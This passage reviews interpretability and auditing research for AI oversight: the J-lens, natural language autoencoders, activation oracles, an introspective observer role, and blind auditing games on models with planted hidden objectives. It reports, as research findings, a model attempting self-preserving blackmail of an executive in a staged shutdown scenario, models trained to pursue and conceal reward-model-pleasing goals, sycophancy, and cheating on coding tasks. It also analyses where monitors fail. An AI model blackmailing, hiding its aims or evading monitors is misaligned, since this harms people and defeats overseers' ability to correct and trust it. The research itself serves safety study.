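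When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered "6" instead of "8". Across 50 two-step questions like this one, such swaps produced the intended new answer 54 per cent of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept also took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, so the swap wasn't just inserting the answer.

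The researchers call the combinations of a few J-lens directions the J-space. To test whether it has a special role, they found directions for the intermediate concepts without using the lens, then split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of a direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61 per cent of questions. Swapping the remainder changed the answer on 28 per cent of questions, which fell to 6 per cent when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

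After this experiment, unexplained variance looks like a weaker measure of fidelity, because an autoencoder could explain 90 per cent of the variance and still miss the small part that determines the model's answer.

The researchers also tested whether the lens could pick out concepts that affect safety. They put Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario where it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens, and the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of another 180. The model's suspicion that it was being tested had therefore prevented some blackmail attempts, but in most runs it refrained even after the removal.

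### What lies outside the J-space

The J-space never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the model's activations, and many tasks don't depend on it. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

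In another task, the model had to continue a text whose lines were roughly equal in length. It broke the lines in about the right places, but no number for the length appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length directly, the number appeared, and swapping it changed the model's answer.

The researchers then removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token across a range of layers. The model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero when they used the widest range of layers. Its accuracy on mathematics problems held up better when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. The J-space seems to hold steps that the model would otherwise have to write down, so inspecting it would usefully complement reading transcripts.

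An overseer who relied on the lens could still miss a great deal. The lens can identify only concepts that match a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It lists concepts without showing how they relate, and the researchers can't make sense of some lists. It also finds little in the first third of the layers, and they don't know whether this is a fact about the model or a flaw in the lens. They don't claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough to catch misbehaviour, because well-practised misbehaviour might bypass the J-space, as line-breaking does.

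Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's tests on its own models. The Hugging Face blog post *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, but this is a much weaker check than an independent replication of the causal tests.

### Building models that are easier to read

Some researchers prefer to train networks that are easier to interpret, instead of decoding ordinary networks after training. An early attempt, in 2022, made the neurons in a layer compete so that each would specialize. More neurons came to represent a single concept, but superposition persisted, because the neurons that lost the competition still held mixtures of concepts at low strength, and a later step in the network amplified these weak signals.

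OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, from 2025, are trained by keeping only the largest weights in each part of the model after each training step and setting the rest to zero. By the end, fewer than 1 in 100 weights may be nonzero, so each neuron receives input from only a few others. The circuits for particular tasks are much smaller than in an ordinary model. The researchers tested these circuits by replacing activations with their average values, and found them both necessary and sufficient for the tasks.

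At a given size, a sparser model is easier to understand but worse at its tasks. Larger sparse models improve this trade-off but need substantially more compute to train than ordinary models. Barez and colleagues report that keeping models readable is still difficult beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than the billions in the language models people use.

The company Guide Labs makes a much more optimistic claim about its own product. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model trained on text that an automated system had labelled with more than 33,000 concepts. Just before the model chooses a word, an added module splits its internal state into labelled concepts $\hat k$, concepts the model discovered for itself $\hat u$, and a remainder $\varepsilon$. With $w_y$ as the model's list of weights for a word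 $y$, the word's score is an exact sum of three contributions:

$$\text{score}(y)=w_y\cdot\hat k+w_y\cdot\hat u+w_y\cdot\varepsilon$$

If these terms were 2, 0.7 and 0.3, the labelled concepts would supply two thirds of the score.

Guide Labs trained models with and without the module across a thousandfold range of compute. By its measurements, the module raised the loss by a small amount that stayed constant as the models grew. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, against 48.2 to 67.3 for six open models that used about 2 to 16 times as much compute. Those models also differed from Steerling-8B in other ways, so the loss comparison is better evidence of how the module affects performance.

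Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that larger models detected the labelled concepts more accurately and kept them more separate from the discovered ones, while more data brought the concepts closer to their human meanings. These are the vendor's own results, and they measure how well the module works as designed. The exact sum covers only the last step and doesn't explain how the layers below produced those concepts. A hidden plan could also affect the output through the discovered concepts or the remainder.

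### The dispute over aims

In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a target for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. The same year Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and co-authored its negative results, argued that interpretability alone would not reliably find deception. The evidence from features and circuits so far supports Nanda's view, because attribution graphs explain too few prompts to show that a model has no faults.

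Barez and colleagues describe two research programmes that respond differently to these limits. Pragmatic interpretability, which Nanda and others set out in 2025, doesn't require a full explanation of a model. Its supporters choose measurable tasks that stand in for future safety problems, such as finding a hidden goal planted in a model. They use whatever works, including methods that don't examine the model's internals. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work this way. It associates both Nanda and Amodei with the approach, even though they disagree about reliable detection.

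Ambitious interpretability aims to reverse-engineer the whole model. Its advocates include Leo Gao, who also worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse models. They argue that partial understanding can't rule out a hidden failure. They propose starting with loose tests of whether features and circuits are faithful to the model, and tightening the tests as methods improve. Gao accepts that current tools fall far short of this goal, and the analysis requires so many resources that it may be impractical for the largest models.

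An incomplete tool may be enough for a developer who only wants clues, but Hubinger's overseer needs one much closer to what the ambitious programme is trying to build.

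## Written explanations of activations tested against known facts

Someone reading a list of active features or J-lens words has to work out how the concepts fit together. An activation verbalizer instead describes the activation in sentences, which are easier to use but also easier to believe when they are wrong. Nobody can look up what an activation encodes, so researchers test verbalizers on facts they can check, such as what the text contained or what the model did next.

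### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, using questions with known answers. In one example, a user tells the assistant to construct a logical paradox about quantum mechanics. Researchers record activations from the conversation and ask the oracle how the assistant engages the user. They know from the user's instruction that the answer is quantum paradoxes. The oracle learns to give that answer from the activations and the question, without seeing the conversation.

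Researchers usually build the oracle from a copy of the model whose activations it will read. In one version for Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, they insert activations from every layer of the original into the matching layers of the copy, at placeholder tokens in its prompt. The copy then answers the question as it would any other.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles from Claude Opus 4.6 and found that rewording a question could shift their scores by about 10 per cent in either direction. The oracles also made things up. One was asked about a model's reply to a question on bypassing electronic locks and gave an unrelated explanation about a memorable brand name. The question itself hints at what to invent, so an oracle asked whether the user is Russian can guess a plausible answer without reading much from the activation.

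Before training on questions, some oracles had learned to reproduce up to 50 tokens of the text leading up to an activation. On one test, the oracles with the most practice at this ignored the question and tried to reproduce the text instead. An overseer who already has the transcript gains nothing from such an answer.

The team used a simple recipe with one narrow set of questions, which probably made these problems worse, but other researchers have found similar problems. In March 2026, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda published the post *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), a paper from the research lab Transluce, cites the post as evidence that verbalizers are prone to confabulation, or making fluent but false statements.

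### How natural language autoencoders learn to describe activations

Oracles can only learn from activations about which researchers already know something. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, avoid this by using the activation itself as the answer key. The verbalizer describes an activation $h$ in a text $z$, and the loss measures how far the reconstructor's rebuilt version falls from the original:

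$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_h\,\mathbb E_{z\sim \mathrm{AV}(h)}\big[\|h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\|_2^2\big]$$

AV is the verbalizer and AR is the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to length 1 and report the fraction of variance explained. This fraction is 1 minus the unexplained share used for sparse autoencoders. If always guessing the average activation gave an error of 0.8 and the reconstructor's error were 0.24, the fraction would be 1 − 0.24/0.8 = 0.7.

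Both parts start as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. The verbalizer receives the activation in place of a token in its prompt. An untrained copy writes nonsense because it has never received an activation there, so the team begins with a warm start. They cut off passages at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" at each cut. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to recover the activations from the summaries. After the warm start, the reconstructions usually explain 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations.

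During the warm start, the verbalizer learns what an explanation should look like from another model's guesses about what a model might be thinking. The team acknowledges that this introduces unknown biases, which it did not study closely.

Reinforcement learning then replaces training on the summaries. It rewards the verbalizer for low reconstruction error, while the reconstructor trains on the verbalizer's descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to how it wrote after the warm start. The finished autoencoders explain 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance. For Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips and raised the fraction of variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71.

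The loss doesn't require readable English, so the two parts could in principle develop a private code. Some early runs without the warm start produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. To check the finished versions for a code, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

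The team also tested whether a reader could use the descriptions to recover facts known in advance. Scores rose during training, but some gains were small. For example, the autoencoder for Opus 4.6 went from 83 to 86 per cent on a set of classification questions. A model that could read the original text would probably have done well on all these tests, so the results show that the descriptions contain information, but not that getting it required the activations.

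### Changing a rhyme

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited one of the verbalizer's descriptions to check whether it captured something the model was using. They gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," which it normally followed with a line ending in "rabbit". The verbalizer's description already mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model had started the second line.

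The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other. This gave them a direction from rabbit to mouse, which they added to the model's activation at the line break. When they added it strongly enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings.

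The method worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense. Replacing the activation outright with one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5 when the researchers used an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier work had found the rhyme plan. The description had evidently captured something that influenced the rhyme, but the rebuilt activation was a poor substitute for the real one.

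The edited text also contained the word "mouse", so steering the model with it might just have made mouse-related words more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6 gave even numbers when its prompt said they would earn a reward, although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions made odd answers more common, even though the edit did not name any number. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the setup, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

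### Themes and invented details

Descriptions often identify the subject correctly but get details wrong. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that did not appear in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to break descriptions into separate claims and check each against the text. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were still related to the subject.

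A claim in a description is more likely to be true if it also appears in the descriptions of nearby tokens. Deleting a true claim also tends to hurt the reconstructor's accuracy more than deleting a false one does, though the difference is too noisy to settle individual cases.

Both clues come from claims about the input text, which the researchers could check. An overseer mainly wants to know what the model believes or intends, and repetition may be a less reliable guide for claims of that kind. A verbalizer that had learned to expect scheming in a certain kind of conversation might report it at every token.

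The autoencoders also copy some of their input, occasionally quoting whole sentences. They can't copy all of it, because the descriptions are under 500 tokens and the training texts are longer. But quoting can lower reconstruction error, so more training could encourage it.

### What reconstruction rewards

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of confabulation stayed roughly flat during training, although training might be expected to reduce it because true claims help reconstruction more than false ones. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models and found that confabulation increased by as much as 11 percentage points, depending on the model and the measure.

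They also tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. The source text contradicted or failed to support between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions. Even so, a language model that saw only a description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96 per cent of the time.

The explanations carried fairly fine detail. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" use the same words, but their explanations should give different answers about who lent the book. Lek and colleagues measured the probability a language model assigned to the right answer when given the correct explanation, then divided it by the probability it assigned when given the explanation of a near-identical text. The typical ratio was about 2 or 3 after the warm start and between 3 and 11 later in training.

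So the explanations became more useful and less accurate at the same time. The reward would allow this, because any wording that helps the reconstructor increases the reward, even if the wording is false. For example, the name of the wrong king can still lead the reconstructor to the right dynasty.

The counts probably overstate how often the explanations misdescribe the activations. A claim is marked unsupported if the source text neither states nor implies it. But a model's activations also contain its predictions about what comes next, so an accurate report of a prediction could fail this check. The counts also depend entirely on another language model's judgments.

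Lek and colleagues also show that the reward can ignore true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. A description that says "right or left" rules out half the possibilities, but the average of right and left is zero, so the reconstructor has no better guess than before. For activations of length 1, the lowest average error it can reach is

$$2-2\|\mu\|$$

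where $\mu$ is the average of the activations that fit the description. For "right or left" this is 2, the same as with no description. For "right or up", the average is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71, so the error falls to about 0.59. Both descriptions rule out two of the four directions, but training rewards only the second.

The proposed remedy, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and has it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", the description "right or left" is now enough to identify the original as "right". The table shows the percentage of claims that the source text contradicted or did not support.

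| Model | Anthropic's release | Standard training, repeated | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1 | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | none tested | 81.3 | 72.8 |

The Flow-NLA explanations were about as useful on average and had fewer writing faults. Most of their claims still failed the check, which isn't surprising, since the new reward doesn't test claims against the text either.

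### Telling a true claim from a false one

An overseer who reads that a user is asking about trademark law may need to know whether the subject is actually copyright. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, an October draft, Denamganaï (2026) tested whether an autoencoder could make distinctions this fine. He used one released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B and treated the autoencoder's own descriptions as true. Another model then changed a single claim in each description, for instance replacing "trademark" with "copyright".

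Denamganaï used the reconstructor as a stand-in for a human monitor. He passed each account through it and checked which result was closer to the real activation. In all 320 comparisons with accounts of other conversations, the original account gave the closer result. Compared with versions in which one claim had been changed, it gave the closer result only 60.2 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent. That figure comes from 35 conversations and has a 95 per cent interval of 47 to 73 per cent, so it could be no better than chance.

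The reconstructor performs poorly because changing one claim in an account barely affects its error. Its rebuilt activation is typically 22 degrees away from the real one, and changing one claim adds an average of 0.06 degrees, whereas switching to the account of another conversation adds nearly 24. Even a light paraphrase that keeps every claim adds 1.78 degrees, so rewording a true account increases the error more than making one of its claims false.

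The false claims don't seem to come from a private code in the wording. When an outside model reworded descriptions without changing their meaning, the median rewrite moved the rebuilt activation only about 2 per cent as far as using a description from another conversation would. This agrees with Anthropic's paraphrase tests. Denamganaï argues instead that training never requires the verbalizer to rule anything out. It learns to write descriptions that identify the activation, and a description can do that perfectly even if one of its claims is false.

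A more serious weakness than the small sample is that the test assumes the verbalizer's own account is true. Lek and colleagues found that the source text did not support 93 per cent of the claims made by Anthropic's released autoencoder for the same model. If a description already had the subject wrong, changing it produces a second false account, and there is no reason to expect the reconstructor to prefer the first. The true rate could therefore be higher than 60.2 per cent. The reconstructor may also be a worse reader than a person, who would notice the word "copyright" at once. Denamganaï calls the reconstructor an upper bound because it has access to the real activation, but he acknowledges that another reader might learn more from the text.

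All his changed claims concern the conversation, which an overseer could simply read. He did not test claims about the model's plans or intentions.

### An observer that shares the model's weights

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* describes a different approach: training the model itself to answer questions about its behaviour. Chat models already have separate roles for the user and the assistant. The researchers added a third role to Qwen3.6-27B, an observer with its own markers in the transcript. Anyone can pause a conversation and ask the observer what the assistant will do next or why it answered as it did. The assistant never sees these exchanges.

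The observer uses the same weights as the assistant, so it computes much the same activations when it processes the conversation. The two roles are separate because the assistant is trained to be helpful and agreeable, while the observer is trained only to be accurate.

The first stage of training used about 50,000 questions with known answers. For half of them, the researchers sampled five replies to a prompt, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote questions about what the replies had in common. The observer had to predict the answers from the prompt alone. For the other half, the researchers instructed the assistant to adopt a trait, such as Victorian formality, and removed the instruction before showing the observer the reply. The observer then had to answer a question about the assistant's behaviour.

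The second stage taught the observer to reason before answering. Some questions asked how often the assistant would show a behaviour if the prompt changed in a particular way. The researchers ran the changed prompt ten times to find out. If $y$ is the measured rate, slightly adjusted to avoid exact zeros and ones, and $p$ the observer's prediction, the reward is

$$1-(p-y)^2$$

If the rate is 20 per cent, a prediction of 70 per cent would score 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and a prediction of 30 per cent would score 0.99. Throughout both stages, extra training steps moved the assistant back towards its original behaviour.

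### How the observer compared with other monitors

The researchers tested the observer on behaviour it had not trained on, and established most of the correct answers by running the assistant many times. To test for sycophancy, they asked the assistant who was in the wrong in an everyday dispute, first neutrally and then after the user had given an opinion. The observer had to say whether the assistant's verdict would have differed without that opinion. Other tests covered wrong answers to questions with a dangerous purpose, cheating on coding tasks, and false claims to be human or to have run code.

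The last test involved estimates that a model's preferences might distort. For example, the assistant might estimate the number of black spots on all living giraffes, and the observer had to predict how the estimate would shift if a high figure triggered a donation to a bad cause.

The table gives the average AUROC over the five tests when each method answered without reasoning first.

| Method | Mean AUROC |
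|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| The same training given to the assistant, with no separate role | 0.877 |
| Assistant trained for general honesty, then asked | 0.864 |
| GLM-5.3, a larger model, reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Original Qwen reading the transcript as an outsider | 0.793 |
| Original assistant, asked directly | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small, trained on the observer's data | 0.684 |
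| Nemotron 3 Super, trained on the observer's data | 0.647 |

The observer's lead over honesty training is modest. With a system prompt asking for honest answers, the honesty-trained model rose to 0.884 and slightly beat the observer on sycophancy and on the dangerous questions. The observer's 0.985 on coding tasks is based on only 20 cheating steps and 20 legitimate ones. The researchers scored only its choices between fixed answers, not its free-form explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how often those explanations are confabulated.

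Training the observer also changed the assistant. Asking the retrained assistant about its behaviour gave an AUROC of 0.892, up from 0.776, and the activation oracle improved from 0.796 to 0.849. The researchers don't know whether the assistant became more honest, behaved more transparently or represented things in a more readable way. When they re-ran some of the training prompts, only 34 per cent of the answers from the hidden-trait set still fitted the assistant's replies, so its behaviour had changed. Because the two roles affect each other, the researchers advise against training the assistant on the observer's reports, which could teach it to evade the observer.

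### Why reading activations lost to reading the transcript

The activation oracle scored lower than GLM-5.3, which was given only the transcript. But GLM-5.3 is a larger and more capable model. When Qwen itself read the transcript as an outsider, it scored 0.793, almost exactly the same as the oracle. Much of the gap could therefore come from model size rather than from the input.

The tests also favored monitors that read the transcript. When an assistant claims to be a human living in Singapore, for example, the lie is in the text. GLM-5.3 scored 0.995 on the tests for false claims to be human and for claims to have run code, while the oracle scored 0.858 on the code claims. Denamganaï's framework predicts such results. An activation need not keep every detail of the text that produced it, so a monitor that reads only activations can do worse on questions that the text answers. The oracle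 was also limited to 2,048 tokens.

In another test, the monitors had to predict features of a reply before the assistant wrote it, such as its opening words, so no transcript contained the answer. The oracle was right 71 per cent of the time, against 63 per cent for the observer and 48 per cent for GLM-5.3. However, a fifth of the oracle's training data was practice at predicting replies, so its score may reflect that training as much as its access to activations.

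Giving the oracle the observer's training data did not close the gap. The oracle improved at spotting cheating on coding tasks but got worse on the other four tests, and its average on the retrained assistant fell from 0.849 to 0.817.

### Why reasoning did not help

When the observer reasoned before answering instead of answering at once, its average fell to 0.823, about the same as GLM-5.3's 0.822 with reasoning. The second stage of training had raised the observer's average with reasoning from 0.719, and its reasoning had grown from about 600 to 1,700 tokens.

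The researchers suspect that the answer format lowers the score after reasoning. Without reasoning, they read the exact probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no". After reasoning, the model writes a percentage instead. A true case at 0.23 and a false one at 0.19 are in the right order, but if the model writes "20%" for both, they tie, and a tie counts as half a correct ordering. Over many pairs, such ties could lower the score considerably.

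The format is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because GLM-5.3 also had to write percentages and its score fell by less than 0.01. Reasoning may have helped GLM-5.3 enough to make up for the coarser answers. The observer's training in reasoning was also short and used questions unlike those in the tests. No experiment has separated these possible causes.

### Does a model have privileged access to itself?

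A model has privileged access if it can use its internals to learn things about itself that other models can't learn as well. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models to describe what activates given features in Llama-3.1-8B. Existing descriptions of those features supplied the known answers. A copy of Llama-3.1-8B described the features better than other models did, including the more capable Llama-3.1-70B.

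The advantage also appeared when the models predicted the effect of replacing some activations or removing a hint from the prompt. On the hint task, Qwen explained both models better than Llama did, though each model still explained itself better than it explained the other.

Li and colleagues also found that a model's success depended on how similar it was to the target. This may be because a copy already uses the same directions for the same concepts, while some of the other models had to learn a translation first. If so, a copy would be good at reading the target's activations, which is useful to an overseer, without having any special capacity for self-examination.

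The Transluce paper bases its claim of privileged access on the two outside models at the bottom of the table, which were trained on the same questions about Qwen but did much worse than the observer. The paper's text gives 0.684 for Inkling-Small, but the best run in its appendix scored 0.663.

Some of the results weaken this comparison. On the tests for false claims to be human or to have run code, neither outside model scored above 0.63, even though GLM-5.3 got nearly everything right from the transcript alone. Those tests don't require access to Qwen's internals, so something else probably went wrong in the outside models' training. On the dangerous questions, Inkling-Small's best run scored 0.851, above the observer's 0.814. The evidence for privileged access is stronger on the distorted estimates and on sycophancy, where the observer scored 0.863 and the outside models reached at most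 0.632.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?: A Reality Check* that claims like these need stricter tests. They set two conditions for introspection. The task must be impossible to solve from the input alone, and the model must represent something about its own internal states, not just use them. Classifying the sentiment of a review, for example, uses a model's internal states but would not count as introspection.

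Researchers re-examined an experiment in which a model learned from examples to predict labels derived from a direction in its activations. A simple classifier given only the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that first represent the tokens, did at least as well as the model. When the researchers shuffled the labels used to fit the direction, so that it no longer matched any meaning in the text, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the most common label.

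Singh and colleagues also looked at a study in which Claude models sometimes detected that researchers had inserted a concept into their activations. They added a condition in which only the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. Four open models often reported that someone had tampered with their activations here too. The models seemed to detect something unusual without distinguishing whether it came from the prompt or from a change to their activations.

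These experiments used models without special training in introspection, so they don't directly contradict Li and colleagues or the observer results. But the same doubts apply. On the sycophancy test, the observer could judge the dispute as Qwen would without the user's opinion, then compare its verdict with the assistant's. An outside model with different moral judgements couldn't do this as well. The observer could then do better because it is the same model as the assistant, without having read anything about how the assistant reached its answer.

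An overseer might accept this, since a monitor that predicts sycophancy is useful however it does so, but it matters more for deception. If a model forms a hidden plan that never affects the behaviour researchers can sample, the observer's training contains no answers about that plan. An observer that reads the plan would then receive the same reward as one that only predicts visible behaviour, which is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge again. The Transluce researchers suggest altering the assistant's internal states directly, which could show whether the observer's answers reflect changes that don't appear in the transcript.

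## Blind audits of models with planted faults

A tool can do well on labelled examples and still be little help to someone who doesn't know what to look for. Researchers test for this with blind audits, often called auditing games. A red team trains a flaw into a model. A blue team then gets the model, a set of tools and a time limit, and has to work out what is wrong.

Because the flaw is planted, a blue team that misses it has clearly failed, and researchers can compare teams or toolkits by how often they find it. An ordinary audit can't show what it missed. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) names this as one of two main problems with audits, along with how much of researchers' time they take.

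### A hidden motive and 52 biases

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the auditing game that most later work builds on. Their target was the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that puts chocolate into recipes. Its hidden objective is to do whatever it believes reward models will score highly, even if users wouldn't want it. Reward models score a language model's answers during training in place of human judges.

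Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the researchers trained the fault into the model. They first trained it on text that included made-up documents about a made-up Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as including chocolate in recipes, but one was to avoid telling users to see a doctor. The researchers then used example answers and reinforcement learning to make the model act on 47 of the 52 preferences and hide that it was doing so.

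The five held-out biases help to show what the model learned. A model with 47 separate habits would have no reason to act on the other five, but a model that aims to please reward models would, because the documents describe all 52. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the target from Llama 3.3 70B with a simpler recipe, and their training also increased the model's use of the held-out biases. A model that aims to please reward models also has a reason to hide that aim, since one listed bias is that reward models give very low scores to answers that admit to flaws in training.

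Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four human teams found the objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that earlier successes on this task relied crucially on access to the training data. Even the evidence from the model's internals depended partly on that data, because the sparse autoencoder in the original audit had been trained on the made-up documents.

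Marks and colleagues also got information out of the model by having it write in voices other than the assistant's. It revealed something about reward-model biases in 1.2 per cent of samples when writing the user's next message, and in 11.4 per cent when continuing a third-person account of the assistant's odd behaviour. Even at the lower rate, 100 independent samples have about a 70 per cent chance of containing at least one revealing answer, though an auditor would still have to notice it.

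Neither trick worked on the Llama replication once the researchers had trained it to resist questioning. They did find one feature that became active when the model exploited several different biases. It came from an ordinary autoencoder that had not been trained on the made-up documents. In the original Llama, this feature responds mostly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, so an auditor who looked up its usual meaning could easily have ignored it. The researchers didn't run a game, so they don't know whether the feature would have helped a blue team.

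### Agents as auditors

Human auditors can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know what the planted fault is. In July 2025 Anthropic instead used an AI agent that could chat with the target model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, the agent guessed from the model's internals that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by chatting with it.

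A single agent solved the Marks game in 13 per cent of runs. Agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, so Anthropic ran many in parallel and used another process to combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 per cent. Ten independent attempts at 13 per cent would include at least one success about 75 per cent of the time, so part of the difficulty may be recognizing the right report among the wrong ones.

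Anthropic found that interpretability tools and data search were both key to winning the game. But it had developed the agent on this same game, so the success rates may be too high. The agents could win with an autoencoder trained on the target's own data but failed with one whose training text left out the made-up documents, so the autoencoder may have been an indirect way to search the training data.

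### Auditing without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues designed their 2026 test to settle this. They trained a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on generic data without the made-up documents. They then gave different sets of tools to an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it didn't know about the original game. To win, the agent had to establish that the target knew its habits exploited documented reward-model biases, so listing the habits was not enough.

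| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the verbalizer | Effect of adding the sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could identify the root cause | No reliable gain |
| Early training text only, including the made-up documents | No benefit | No reliable gain |
| All of it | Higher success rate | No reliable gain |

When the agent won without the data, it typically asked for a recipe, saw chocolate in it and ran the verbalizer on the reply. Some of the resulting descriptions, mostly those at the token that opens the assistant's turn, referred to the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected this habit to the others. This is the clearest case in these games where inspecting internals revealed something that neither conversation nor searching the data had.

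Searching the training data was still very effective when the agents looked in the right place. Agents given only the early training text did better than agents given all the data. The agents with all the data seemed to assume that the fault came from the later stages and searched mainly there. Those with only the early text often searched for "reward model" and found the made-up paper almost at once.

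The verbalizer's success also depended partly on the researchers knowing which layer to use. They chose one where previous work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Another verbalizer, trained at a later layer two thirds of the way through the target, often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. Auditors of an unfamiliar model wouldn't have that hint and might have to train verbalizers at several layers. The verbalizer also started with some knowledge of the made-up paper because it was a copy of the target, though auditors of a real model would have the same advantage.

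The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from internals, which the 2025 grader had undervalued. They tuned the new rules against 22 reports that two of them had marked by hand. Because the grading rules and the agent both changed, the new success rates can't be compared directly with the 13 and 42 per cent from 2025. The verbalizer helped agents explain the habits they found but didn't significantly increase the number they found.

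### Thirteen toolkits and 56 models

All of these results come from one planted objective. *AuditBench* covers 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, quietly favouring Russia's interests and faking solutions to impossible coding problems. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, by training on conversations that show it or on documents that describe it. They then trained each version not to confess, again in two ways, which gives 56 models.

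The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and most toolkits gave it one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent submitted up to ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them was right. The agent did 16 runs per model with each toolkit, for a total of 896 runs per toolkit.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
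| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0 |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2 |
| Fixing the first words of the reply, with a helper model | 51.6 |
| Any of those three without the helper | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9 |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3 |

The best tools worked without inspecting the model's internals. Honesty steering, which changes those internals, made the target models report faults they didn't have and led the agent to pursue false leads.

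How much the internal tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target. The five tools averaged 46.9 per cent, against 40.2 for chat alone, on the easiest targets, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession. The tools made almost no difference when the behaviour came from conversations. They did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than chat alone on targets with the stronger training, which also penalized confessions directly.

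One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation that appeared only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. On the easiest version, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 8 runs, because it could use features about AI governance to choose its questions, and with an activation oracle it succeeded in 14. Two of the tools with helper models reached 15, so access to the internals gave a large advantage over plain questioning but none over the best questioning tools.

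Another model gave Anthropic researchers nothing but praise and treated everyone else normally. None of the internal tools helped the agent find this. When the agent had the model write user messages, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could surface the right evidence without helping the agent. For the model that faked coding solutions, the autoencoder returned features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. A stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 might make better use of the same evidence, so the low scores for internal tools partly reflect the agent's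 ability.

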